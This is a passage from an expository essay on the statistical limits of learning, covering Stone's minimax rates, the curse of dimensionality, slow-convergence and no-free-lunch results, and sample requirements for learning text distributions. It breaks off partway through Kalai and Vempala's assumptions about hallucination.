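In the six-dimensional example, there are about 1,000 cells with about 100 examples each, so any estimator gets roughly 160 directions wrong. With so many cells, the fraction of wrong guesses varies little by chance. This explains why the 1982 theorem is stronger in one respect. For a suitable constant c, the probability that the worst-case error exceeds c·n^(−r) tends to 1.

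### A local average that reaches the limit

For p ≤ 1, a simple method attains the rate. To estimate the function at x, average the y-values of all examples within a distance h of x. This estimate has two sources of error:

- The function may differ from its value at x by up to C·h^p within the window. This is the bias.
- The average of about n·h^d noisy values has a variance of about σ²/(n·h^d).

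The expected squared error is therefore at most about

C²·h^(2p) + σ²/(n·h^d)

Widening the window increases the first term and decreases the second. Their sum is near its minimum when the two are equal, at h^(2p+d) = σ²/(C²·n). Up to a constant factor, this h is also the width of the largest undetectable bump, and the root-mean-square error is again proportional to n^(−p/(2p+d)). The lower and upper bounds agree because both come from comparing how much the function changes across a distance h with how much noise remains after averaging over that distance.

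For p > 1, a plain average generally does not take advantage of the extra smoothness. Stone instead fits a polynomial of degree k to the examples in the window by least squares and uses its value at x as the estimate. For p = 2, the polynomial is a plane that can tilt. The window's width is proportional to n^(−1/(2p+d)), so using the method requires knowing p. For densities, Stone uses a kernel estimator, which places a small bump of probability on every example and adds the bumps up, like a histogram with smooth edges.

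Both methods are simple, but in the worst case over a class of smooth functions, a deep network can improve on them only by a constant factor.

### Whole densities and KL divergence

The 1982 paper covers only regression, but generative models learn distributions. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, found the optimal rate for whole densities by a method that needs no special construction of bumps. Let M(ε) be the logarithm of the largest number of densities in the class that are all at least ε apart. The optimal error ε then satisfies, up to constants,

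n·ε² = M(ε)

The left side bounds the information that n examples provide about which of these densities is true, and the right side is the information needed to identify it. If the examples provide only half of that information, any method chooses the wrong density at least about half the time.

For a class of smoothness p, the counting argument for network size shows that M(ε) is about ε^(−d/p) bits. Substituting this into the equation gives Stone's rate, ε = n^(−p/(2p+d)).

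So the same number of bits, about ε^(−d/p), limits both representation and learning. Learning the hardest function in the class takes about ε^(−d/p)/ε² examples, because each example provides only about ε² bits.

Yang and Barron proved the result for squared L2 distance and KL divergence when the densities stay between two positive constants. The optimal KL divergence is of order ε² = n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

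### The number of examples needed to halve the error

If the error is proportional to n^(−p/(2p+d)), halving it requires 2^((2p+d)/p) = 2^(2+d/p) times as many samples. The table gives this factor for several dimensions.

| Dimension d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 8 |
| 100 | 5.1 × 10^30 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 4,096 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 10^925 | 10^463 | 10^93 |

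The factor never falls below 4, because averaging out noise already takes four times as much data to halve the error. Any increase above 4 comes from the ratio d/p. Statisticians call this exponential growth with d the curse of dimensionality. KL divergence behaves like a squared error, so halving it takes only the square root of the factor in the table. For the small colour image with p = 2, that is still about 10^231.

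The factor depends on the ratio of dimension to smoothness, not on the dimension alone. If p were half of d, the factor would be 16 in any dimension. For the 32 by 32 image, the function would then need 1,536 bounded derivatives.

### Exact observations

Kohler and Krzyżak (2012) proved in *Optimal global rates of convergence for interpolation problems with random design* that even without noise, which the bump argument depends on, the optimal rate for regression is no better than n^(−p/d).

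The proof divides the unit cube into about n cells, each with a bump that points up or down. If n inputs land at random, about 37% of the cells receive none. The data, however exact, contain no information about the direction of the bump in an empty cell. The cells have side n^(−1/d), so the bumps have height n^(−p/d), and the average error is at least a constant times n^(−p/d). For p ≤ 1 and d > p, copying the y-value of the nearest example attains this rate.

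Choosing the inputs doesn't improve the rate either. In *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems*, Kohler (2013) let the learner pick each input after seeing all earlier answers. If the input space is divided into 2n cells, n observations leave at least half of them empty, so the rate remains n^(−p/d), even for a function that stays fixed as n grows. Splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, attain this rate from observations on a regular grid.

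Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/p) exact examples or ε^(−(2+d/p)) noisy ones. Noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/ε² whatever the dimension, which is a factor of 100 for an error of 0.1. The factor ε^(−d/p) grows exponentially with d because of the empty space between examples. With n = 100,000 and p = 2, and ignoring constants, replacing noisy data with exact data reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02 in six dimensions, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 in a hundred dimensions.

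DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, combined the two cases in one formula. For smoothness of the kind used here and moderate noise, the optimal error is, up to constants,

n^(−p/d) + (σ²/n)^(p/(2p+d))

The first term is the error that would remain with exact data, and the second is the error added by noise. They are equal when σ is about n^(−p/d), so noise matters only if its standard deviation exceeds the error that would remain without it. In a hundred dimensions with 100,000 examples, that threshold is about 0.79.

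Density estimation has no noiseless case. A sample of photographs contains no measurement of their density at any point, so an estimator has to rely on counts of nearby photographs, which vary randomly from sample to sample however precisely a camera records each image.

### How soon the rate applies

Stone's theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit while d stays fixed, and they leave the constants unspecified. This seriously limits their use in high dimension. For a 32 by 32 colour image with p = 2 and a trillion examples, the formula h = n^(−1/(2p+d)) gives a bump of width 0.99, which nearly fills the cube. Even two cells per side would require about 10^926 examples. We therefore can't determine from Stone's theorems alone how badly a sample of a trillion images would do.

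*Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (McDonald, 2017) makes the dependence on d explicit for densities. The worst-case error is of order (d^d/n^p)^(1/(2p+d)). With p = 2, this expression drops below 1 only when n exceeds 10^5 in ten dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred. For the error to vanish as both d and n grow, d must grow slightly more slowly than log n, so multiplying d by ten requires raising n to roughly the tenth power. But McDonald's lower bound also holds only above a minimum sample size, which rises steeply with d.

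A theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski avoids this problem. It covers functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that have derivatives of every order, with the function and all its derivatives between −1 and 1. As *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) recounts, any method that uses fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ exact observations has a largest error of 1 in the worst case, which is no better than guessing zero everywhere.

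A short argument proves it. Group the coordinates in pairs and let t₁ = x₁ + x₂, t₂ = x₃ + x₄ and so on. In four dimensions, consider all functions of the form

a + b·t₁ + c·t₂ + e·t₁·t₂

These functions have four free coefficients, and the corresponding functions in d dimensions have 2^⌊d/2⌋. Requiring a function to be zero at a given point imposes one linear equation on its coefficients. If there are fewer observed points than coefficients, some function f in the family is therefore zero at every observed point but not everywhere. We can rescale f so that its largest absolute value is 1. Since f is linear in each t and changes by at most 2 as t runs from 0 to 2, its slope is at most 1, and the same reasoning applies to its higher derivatives. Both f and −f therefore belong to the class and produce the same data, all zeros. At a point where f equals 1 or −1, any estimate is wrong by at least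 1 for one of the two functions.

For the 32 by 32 image, the theorem requires at least 2^1,536, or about 10^462, observations. The curse of dimensionality remains even when the smoothness p is unlimited, because it is in the constants, which the rates in the table above leave out. This bound is for the largest error anywhere in the cube, but the average error may be much smaller.

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is therefore correct if p stays fixed as d grows. But justifying it for samples of realistic size requires results like this one as well as Stone's.

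### Why the size of the network does not appear

The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error over all possible estimators, so none of these formulas contains a number of parameters, layers or training steps. For exact data, Krieg and Ullrich's *Approximation of Functions* (2026) splits every method into a step that collects n measurements and a step that reconstructs the function from them. The second step is "in principle arbitrary", so it may be a network of any size, a lookup table, or a procedure that no computer could finish.

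They also describe the best possible reconstruction, which is the guess whose greatest distance from any function in the class that agrees with the data is smallest. No method can guarantee an error smaller than that distance. For example, if an unknown function on a circle of circumference 1 has a slope between −1 and 1, and we observe that it is zero at ten evenly spaced points, it could still rise to 0.05 or fall to −0.05 halfway between two neighbouring points. Guessing zero there has a worst-case error of 0.05, and no other guess does better. This limit depends on the class of functions and the observed points, not on the model used.

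Network size still matters when the network is too small. The standard approximation error for N parameters, N^(−p/d), equals Stone's rate when N = n^(d/(2p+d)), which is about 1,000 in the six-dimensional example, or one parameter per cell. A network with far fewer parameters does worse than the data allow. A network with a million parameters can represent much finer detail than 100,000 noisy examples can determine.

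However, extra parameters are not necessarily harmful. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov showed in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* that some methods attain the optimal rate even though they fit every noisy training example exactly. So a model that fits its training set perfectly may still learn as fast as Stone's theorems permit, but it cannot learn faster in the worst case.

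That leaves two ways to reduce the worst-case error: more data or a smaller class of possible functions. Stone's *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (1985) restricts the class to sums of one-variable functions and shows that these can be learned at the one-dimensional rate.

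## What a worst-case bound says about one distribution, and about "any distribution"

Stone's lower bounds concern the worst function in a class at each sample size, and the worst function can change as the sample grows. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the bumps too small to detect with 100,000 examples are 0.1 wide. With 10^10 examples, the undetectable bumps are 0.01 wide, and the 0.1-wide bumps are easy to detect. But the distribution of photographs stays the same however many photographs we collect. The pessimistic argument therefore has to infer that one fixed target is hard at every sample size from the fact that each sample size has some hard target, and that inference is not valid in general.

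### Every target easy, the worst case hopeless

*Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) contains an extreme counterexample. The task is to learn from labelled examples whether a number belongs to an unknown finite set. The rule is to answer "yes" only for numbers labelled "yes" in the sample, so the only mistakes are on members of the set missing from the sample. If the set has ten members and each appears with probability 0.1, the expected error after n examples is 0.9^n, or about 0.00003 for n = 100. The expected error falls exponentially for every finite set and every distribution of the inputs.

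Yet the worst-case error of this rule never falls as n grows. At n = 100, the set could have a million equally likely members, which gives an error of 0.9999, and at any larger n, a large enough set gives the same error. No other rule gets its worst-case error below ¼ at any n, for a reason given under "No free lunch" below. So a minimax bound alone leaves open the possibility that every individual target is easy to learn.

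### Targets that stay hard

In other problems, some fixed targets do stay hard. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" up to an unknown threshold z and "no" above it. After n examples, z could be anywhere between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no", a gap of about 2/n on average. Guessing the middle of the gap gives an average error of about 1/(2n), and no rule does better when z is random. Antos and Lugosi prove that for every learning method there is a fixed z for which the method's expected error is above (1 − ε)/(2n) at infinitely many n, however small ε is.

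The proof draws z at random once, before any data arrive. If we count only mistakes near the threshold, the average error over all z is at least about 1/(2n) at every n, and no single z has an error above about 2/n. If almost every z eventually had an error well below the average, the few others could not make up the difference, because their errors are capped. The argument fails without such a cap. Antos and Lugosi describe a problem in which the error for each target falls exponentially but the average over random targets falls slowly, because the targets that account for the average become rarer as n grows.

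With k thresholds to learn instead of one, the bound becomes k/(2n). It also applies to classifiers with d inputs and one hidden layer of m threshold units, where k = m × d. For 100 units and 10 inputs, the error on some fixed target is above roughly 500/n for infinitely many n.

*On Estimating a Density Using Hellinger Distance and Some Other Strange Facts* (Birgé, 1986) gives a lower bound for a fixed smooth density that comes very close to the minimax rate. In one dimension, Stone's rate for the squared error is n^(−2p/(2p+1)) for densities of smoothness p. Given any sequence that falls to zero, such as 1/log n or a much slower one, for every estimator there is a fixed density of smoothness p whose error is at least about as large as Stone's rate times that sequence at infinitely many n. Birgé measures the error in squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the true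 and estimated densities. *Lower bounds on the rate of convergence of nonparametric regression estimates* (Antos, Györfi and Kohler, 2000) treats the corresponding question for regression.

Birgé's density has bumps of infinitely many sizes. Bumps of the first size cover about half of the interval, bumps of the second size about a quarter, and so on. Bumps of the kth size are undetectable with a sample of size nₖ. The extra factor is necessary because each size covers a smaller share of the interval than the one before.

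These theorems narrow the gap in the pessimistic argument, but they don't show that photographs or texts are hard targets. The hard target depends on the estimator, so a different estimator may learn it quickly. The "infinitely many n" can also all be sample sizes that nobody will ever reach. In Birgé's construction the sizes n₁, n₂, ... are very far apart, and between them an estimator that has resolved the larger bumps can be very accurate, because the smaller ones are too low to matter much. The proofs also use bumps whose directions follow no pattern that an estimator could exploit. Whether real data contain such patternless detail is an empirical question, so premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that natural data are no easier than the worst case, still needs evidence.

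### Consistency for every distribution

A positive result also exists for fixed targets. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, calls a regression estimator weakly universally consistent if its expected squared error tends to zero for every distribution of (x, y) in which y² has a finite average. It is strongly universally consistent if the error itself tends to zero with probability one. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, credit Stone's 1977 theorem on nearest neighbours as the first result of this kind.

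Stone's method is consistent only if the number k of neighbours it averages grows without limit while k/n tends to zero. Taking k = √n satisfies both conditions. With 10,000 examples, the method averages the nearest 100, or 1% of the sample, and with 100 million examples it averages the nearest 10,000, or 0.01%. Averaging more neighbours reduces noise, and using a smaller share of the sample keeps them close to x.

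A histogram does the same for densities. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, prove that its total variation distance from the truth tends to zero for every density, if the cells shrink and the number of cells in any bounded region grows more slowly than n. The proof has two parts:

- **Bias.** Even with unlimited data, a histogram gives only the average density in each cell. For a continuous density on a bounded region, these averages approach the density itself as the cells shrink. Every other density lies within any chosen distance of a continuous function, and averaging over cells cannot increase that distance.
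- **Noise.** With m cells, the random errors in the observed frequencies add up to at most about √(m/n), which tends to zero.

The proof gives no rate because the continuous function in the first part may be extremely jagged, which would require extremely small cells. Devroye (1982), in *Topics in global convergence of density estimates*, adds that most reasonable density estimators converge either for every density or for none, so converging for every density doesn't make a method especially good. For 64 by 64 colour images, splitting each of the 12,288 dimensions in two already makes 2^12,288 (about 10^3,699) cells, yet the histogram is still consistent.

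Some distributions have no density, so a result for every density does not cover every distribution. For any estimator, Devroye and Györfi construct a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 for which the total variation distance between the estimate and the distribution stays at ¼ or more for all n. Each digit of the random number is either always 0 or a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, so estimating the distribution requires determining which digits are random. The probability that a given random digit is 0 in all of 30 examples is about one in a billion, but the number has infinitely many digits, so some random digits still look constant. The event "this digit is 0" has probability 1 for a constant digit and ½ for a random one, so any estimate of that probability is off by at least ¼ in one of the two cases.

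Under weaker measures of distance, the problem disappears. For every distribution on the real line, the proportion of examples below a given value converges to the true probability, uniformly over all values. KL divergence is stricter than total variation. Devroye and Györfi report that for every estimator there is a distribution on the positive whole numbers, with finite entropy, from which the estimator's KL divergence is infinite. An estimator can be consistent in KL divergence if we know a reference distribution from which the truth has finite KL divergence. The estimator then mixes a little of the reference into a histogram, so it never gives zero probability to an outcome the reference allows.

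The claim that a model "can learn any distribution" is correct in the sense that some methods converge to the true density, whatever it is, but the theorems set no limit on how many examples this takes.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

No such limit exists, even for distributions of a single number between 0 and 1. Devroye (1983), in *On arbitrarily slow rates of global convergence in density estimation*, considered densities on this interval that never exceed 2. The error is the integral of the absolute difference between the estimated and true densities (the L1 distance), which is twice their total variation distance. For every estimator and every sequence that falls to zero, some density in this class has an expected error above the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes n.

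Birgé showed that the bound holds for every n, not just infinitely many, provided that the sequence starts low enough. *Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé* (Devroye, 1995) gives a short proof for decreasing sequences that start at 1/32 or below. For example, the sequence could stay above 0.03 until n reaches 10^100 and then fall towards zero. For any estimator, there is then a density for which the expected error stays above 0.03 at every sample size up to 10^100. A histogram estimator of the kind described above still converges to that density eventually.

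The idea is to hide infinitely many coin tosses in the density. For a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the argument can run as follows:

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into infinitely many pieces, numbered from longest to shortest, and cut each piece in half. Toss a coin for each piece, and let the density be 2 on the half that the coin picks and 0 on the other half. The probability of each piece then equals its length, whatever the coins show.
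2. A piece that contains no examples gives no information about its coin. On a piece of length L, the two possible densities are 2L apart. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least L for one of them, and that one is the truth with probability ½.
3. n examples land in at most n pieces. Let the lengths shrink so gradually that any n pieces after the nth make up only a small part of everything after the nth. Almost all of this tail is then empty of examples. The lengths can also shrink slowly enough for the tail to be at least nine times a_n at every n.
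4. The tail consists of many short pieces with independent coins, so its contribution to the error rarely falls below a quarter of its empty length. With suitable lengths, the probabilities of this happening add up to less than ½ over all n. So with a probability of more than ½, counting the randomness of both the coins and the samples, the error is above 2a_n at every n.
5. Some fixed outcome of the coins must then give errors above 2a_n at every n with a probability of at least ½ over the samples alone. The density for that outcome has an expected error of at least a_n at every n.

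In a simpler version with a million equal pieces, a sample of 100,000 examples leaves about 90% of the pieces empty. The L1 error, averaged over the coins, is therefore at least 0.9, out of a maximum of 2.

Stone's smooth classes exclude such densities because all the densities in a class share one bound on their derivatives, which forces narrow bumps to be low. The bound has to be shared, since Birgé's slow densities each have derivatives of every order inside the interval, but no single bound covers them all. Even a shared bound isn't enough if the densities may spread over regions of any size. Birgé explains that stretching jagged densities over a long enough interval makes them as smooth as desired without changing the total variation distances between them.

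Assuming a known bound on the slope and a known bounded region makes the problem much easier. In one dimension, these assumptions guarantee an error of about n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million examples, whereas no rate is guaranteed without them. They don't remove the curse of dimensionality in high dimensions.

### No free lunch

The coin-tossing argument also gives a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns yes-or-no classification at a fixed sample size. Take 2n equally likely inputs and label each by a coin toss. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. Averaged over all possible labellings, any rule is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. For every rule, there is therefore at least one labelling on which its error is at least ¼. This labelling contains no noise, so a rule that matched it would make no mistakes.

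Averaged over all possible labellings, every rule is equally accurate on unseen inputs, even one that ignores the data. But this average weights all labellings equally, and nearly all of them are patternless, so it has little bearing on a task whose labels follow a pattern, such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The slow-rate theorems combine infinitely many patternless problems into one density, so that however large the sample, some of them remain unsolved.

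The no-free-lunch theorem also explains why universality and guaranteed learning conflict. The VC dimension V of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If V is finite, some rule trained on n examples has an expected error of at most V/n for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs. Antos and Lugosi give this bound and a lower bound on the worst-case error that is a constant multiple of V/n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that if V is infinite, then for every n, every rule has an expected error above a fixed constant on some noiseless problem.

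A universal class of networks can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of points, so it has infinite VC dimension. The universality that supports premise 3 of the optimistic argument therefore rules out a uniform guarantee for premise 4.

This result applies to the argument that one can always use a larger network, but not directly to a single network of fixed size, because such a network is not universal. Even with the growing series of classes that Sutherland describes, nobody knows in advance which class will be the first to contain a good enough approximation to the target.

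### Measuring the error on one target

For one fixed target, we can measure a model's error instead of bounding it. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, the average loss on 10,000 fresh examples has a standard error of at most 0.005. This holds for any model and any distribution, in any dimension.

The lowest error that any predictor could reach is much harder to estimate. Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimate of it converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions, even when x is a positive whole number and y is 0 or 1. This is because labels that look like coin tosses may be a fixed but patternless function of x. If every x in the sample appears only once, the two cases can produce identical-looking data, even though the lowest possible error under squared loss is ¼ for fair coin tosses and 0 for a fixed function.

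A bound on the slope of the regression function makes the lowest possible error easier to estimate, because neighbouring examples then have nearly the same average y. Devroye and colleagues estimate it from the differences between neighbouring y-values. For n examples in d dimensions, with d at least 5, their bound on the estimate's error is of order n^(−2/d). In a hundred dimensions, halving this bound takes about 10^15 times as many examples. We can therefore measure a model's loss accurately on a test set, but without further assumptions we cannot tell from the test set how much of that loss a better model could remove.

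## The corresponding limits for text, where the data are sequences of symbols

Stone's theorems assume that a small change in x changes the unknown function or density only slightly. Tokens have no natural equivalent of a small change. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "car", and replacing one with the other changes what is likely to follow. The limits on learning from text depend instead on the number of possible outcomes.

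### Learning a distribution over k outcomes

With no assumptions about the distribution, the natural estimate of an outcome's probability is its share of the n observations in the sample. If k outcomes each have probability 1/k, each share is off by about √(1/(kn)), so the k errors add up to about √(k/n). Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, show that no estimator improves on this order in the worst case. For fixed k and large n, the smallest worst-case L1 error is about √(2(k − 1)/(πn)), and the total variation distance is half of that.

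Learning the distribution of a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to within a total variation distance of 0.01 takes about 80 million examples. There are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, strings of ten tokens, and learning their distribution to within even 0.1 takes about 10^48 examples.

Halving this error takes four times as many examples whatever the length of the strings, whereas Stone's factor grows with the dimension. But this rate applies only once n is at least comparable to k. If n is much smaller than k, no estimator is consistent. The curse of dimensionality therefore still affects text, through the size of k rather than the exponent of n.

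Nearly all strings of ten tokens are gibberish, so limiting the entropy H of the distribution might give a better bound. Some such limit is necessary when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no sample size is then enough for every distribution. If the entropy is at most H nats (natural-log units), the optimal worst-case total variation distance is about H/ln n, so halving the distance requires squaring the sample size n.

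The slowness comes from rare outcomes. Suppose a share q of the probability is spread evenly over slightly more than n outcomes, and the rest is on one outcome. The entropy is then roughly q·ln n, but a sample of n examples misses many rare outcomes. If strings of ten tokens have an entropy of 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, the worst-case distance after a trillion examples (ln n = 27.6) is still about 0.75. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't make a distribution easy to learn.

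### Predicting the next token from the last m

A language model has to learn next-token probabilities from long texts whose tokens depend on one another. The simplest model of such data is a Markov chain of order m, in which the next token's distribution depends only on the last m tokens. With k possible tokens, there are k^m contexts with k probabilities each, or k^(m+1) probabilities in all.

Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, found how well any method can predict the next token after seeing one sequence of length n. For chains of order 1 with at least three states, the optimal worst-case KL divergence is, up to constants,

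(k²/n) × log(n/k²)

For any fixed order m of 2 or more, k^(m+1) replaces k², and the constant depends on m. Both formulas hold only when n is at least some multiple of the number of unknown probabilities. For independent tokens, the rate is k/n.

The logarithm arises because a chain can stay in one state for most of the sequence, so that only the last t tokens carry information about the other states, where t can be any number up to n. The error is then about k²/t, and averaging this over t produces the logarithm. If the chain moves between states quickly enough, the rate is just k²/n, the same as for independent data with equally many unknown probabilities.

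The table shows how many tokens these formulas require for a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and ignoring constants.

| Tokens of context m | Unknown probabilities | Tokens of text needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^4 | 5 × 10^5 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^10 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 9 | 10^47 | 3 × 10^48 |

Ten trillion tokens (10^13) would be plenty for one token of context but far too few for two, and language models use contexts of many thousands of tokens. The pessimistic argument therefore has a version for text that needs no smoothness assumption, and the data requirements are just as bad.

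### Sharing evidence between contexts

These bounds allow each context to have next-token probabilities unrelated to those of any other. Real contexts are related, so evidence about one can be evidence about another. For example, much the same words are likely after "the cat sat on the" and "the kitten sat on the".

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, built a model around this idea. They observed that a test sentence will probably differ from every training sentence, and proposed learning a vector for each word so that the model learns about exponentially many similar sentences from each training sentence. For example, if each word in a ten-word sentence has five near-equivalents (counting the word itself), the model learns about 5^10, or nearly ten million, sentences from that one.

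Shalizi describes the attention layers of a transformer as a method that statisticians have used since 1964, kernel smoothing. In the *Notebooks* entry *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the starting point is a set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n) and a new point x. The kernel smoother estimates y at x by a weighted average:

estimate = [y₁K(x₁, x) + … + y_nK(x_n, x)] / [K(x₁, x) + … + K(x_n, x)]

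The kernel K measures similarity. Attention uses K(u, v) = exp(Au · Bv), where training adjusts the matrices A and B. If Au · Bv is 2, 1 and 0 for three points, their kernel values are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and their weights in the average are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The attention formula resembles Stone's local average, with weights that fall gradually as similarity decreases. However, attention averages over the tokens of the current text, not over the training set, which the model does not keep. Training combines evidence from different texts less directly, through parameters that all contexts share. A training step on one context therefore also changes the predictions for every context that the network represents by a similar vector.

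Such sharing accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Suppose a context occurs 4 times in the training data and similar contexts occur another 400 times. If the next token is "mat" with probability 0.3, the standard error of an estimate from the 4 occurrences is 0.23. Pooling all 404 reduces it to 0.02. Pooling is better unless the probability in the similar contexts differs from 0.3 by more than about 0.2. Pooling also gives an estimate for contexts that never occur in the training data, where counting gives none. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, credits it with letting models produce sensible text after prompts they never saw in training.

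Pooling data across contexts can improve predictions without contradicting the minimax bounds. If every context had its own random next-token distribution, pooling would make predictions worse. It helps only when the class of distributions is restricted, as the class of functions is in Stone's additive models.

### One bit of memory

How much a restriction can help depends on finding the right description of the data. Shalizi's favourite example is the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which 1s come in blocks of even length. It has two hidden states:

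- **State A:** toss a fair coin. On heads, write 0 and stay in A. On tails, write 1 and go to B.
- **State B:** write 1 and return to A.

The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. A Markov model of order 10 cannot determine this when the last ten symbols are all 1s, which happens about 3% of the time. Raising the order to 20 reduces this to 0.1% but increases the number of possible contexts from 232 to 28,656. No Markov model of finite order is exact.

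Shalizi argues that language models are in the same position, because they ignore everything beyond a maximum context length. With more data and larger models they could handle longer contexts, but they would never switch to the two-state description, which uses data much more efficiently. The argument is strongest for a model that stores a separate rule for each context, which a transformer does not have to do. For any bounded context length, some transformer computes whether the last block of 1s is even or odd, and it fails only when the block fills the entire context. This does not show that training would find such a transformer.

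Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, showed how much the right description helps for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen Markov chain determines the probabilities of the visible symbols, as in the even process. For a fixed number of states and symbols, the optimal worst-case KL divergence is of order (log n)/n. The best earlier guarantee, obtained by approximating the process with finite-order Markov chains in a slightly different setting, was of order 1/log n. For n = 1,000,000 symbols, ignoring constants, the two rates are about 0.00001 and 0.07.

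With many hidden states, computing time becomes the obstacle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are hidden Markov models with a fixed number of states, but a vocabulary that grows with n, for which no polynomial-time algorithm has a worst-case error that tends to zero. The data contain enough information to learn these models, but extracting it would take too long.

### Lempel–Ziv coding

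Text also has an equivalent of the universally consistent density estimators. A compression method that encodes a text in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2^(−L), and ratios of such probabilities give next-token predictions, so a good compressor is also a language model.

The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the basis of the program gzip, compresses text by building a dictionary. It repeatedly cuts off the shortest stretch not yet in the dictionary and adds it as a new entry. For example, it cuts "aabaabaab" into a, ab, aa, b and aab. Each new entry of more than one letter is an earlier entry plus one letter, so the algorithm can encode it as the earlier entry's number and the added letter. As the text gets longer, the entries get longer and compression improves.

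Lempel–Ziv coding uses no knowledge of grammar or meaning, yet it is universal. For every stationary and ergodic source (roughly, one whose statistics do not change over time and show up in any long enough sample), the number of bits it uses per symbol approaches the entropy rate, the lowest possible average, as the sequence gets longer.

But convergence can be very slow, because the dictionary contains only exact strings, so "the cat sat" and "the kitten sat" are always separate entries. If text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, there are about 2^(3L) typical strings of L tokens. A corpus of 10^13 tokens can contain most of them only up to a length of about 14. Doubling that length would require squaring the size of the corpus.

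Shalizi proposed an experiment that would give Lempel–Ziv coding as much memory as a large language model, train it on the same text and put it in a chatbot. Because Lempel–Ziv is universal, its predictions should eventually be comparable to the model's, but Shalizi doubts that even web-scale data are enough. The closest experiment he found used ordinary gzip, which has much less memory. If a language model does far better than Lempel–Ziv with equal memory on the same text, it must be because the model pools contexts in a way that suits human text.

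### More possible continuations, slower learning

Pooling gives each context more evidence, but some contexts need more than others. After "the capital of France is", one token is very likely, while after "my favourite food is", hundreds are plausible. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied how the number k of plausible next tokens affects learning. This number depends on the context and is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size.

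The statistical part is the rate k/n from the start of this section, where n is now the number of times the context occurs. Just seeing each of k equally likely tokens at least once takes about k × ln k + 0.58k examples, or about 520 for k = 100.

Zucchet and colleagues also found costs that come from the network and its training. They analysed the last layer of a language model, which turns a vector of h numbers into scores for the whole vocabulary, for contexts with k equally likely next tokens:

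- **Storage.** The number of contexts whose distributions the layer can store is proportional to its number of weights divided by k.
- **Vector size.** Representing every possible set of k tokens exactly requires h to be at least 2k, so a thousand plausible tokens require 2,000 numbers.
- **Training time.** After a long training time t, the KL divergence is about k/t, if k is much smaller than the vocabulary. More plausible tokens do not change the rate 1/t, but they raise the error in proportion.
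- **Sampling noise.** Training shows the model one sampled token at a time, not the whole distribution. With a constant learning rate, this leaves an error that further training does not remove. It is zero for k = 1 and rises towards a fixed ceiling as k grows.

To test these predictions, they trained transformers on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, with probabilities taken from a collection of short stories, so they knew the true distribution for each of about 1.1 million contexts. Since real probabilities are unequal, they replaced k with the exponential of the entropy, which is 2.8 for probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. Among contexts that occurred equally often, errors were larger in those with a larger number of plausible next words, mainly because the models gave too much probability to words that never follow the context. Longer training reduced errors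 about equally in all contexts. Using larger vectors in the last layer, or training on the full distribution instead of sampled words, helped mostly in contexts with many plausible next words.

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues used the language model OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in and compared the 1-billion-parameter version with it. They estimated how often a context occurs by counting contexts with similar vectors. The same pattern appeared, though less cleanly. This comparison measures disagreement between two models rather than error, and the larger model may have the same weakness. Some rare contexts were also easy, because the model could copy the next token from earlier in the text. One would expect such exceptions if a shared rule can replace evidence about each context.

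### Facts that no other text reveals

Some contexts share no rule, so pooling data across them does not help. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict another person's. This is the coin-tossing argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem, with 365 possible outcomes instead of two.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a lower bound on hallucination, the generation of plausible but false statements. Their main result assumes the following:

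- Training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and all these facts are true.
- False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they have the same expected frequency in new documents.
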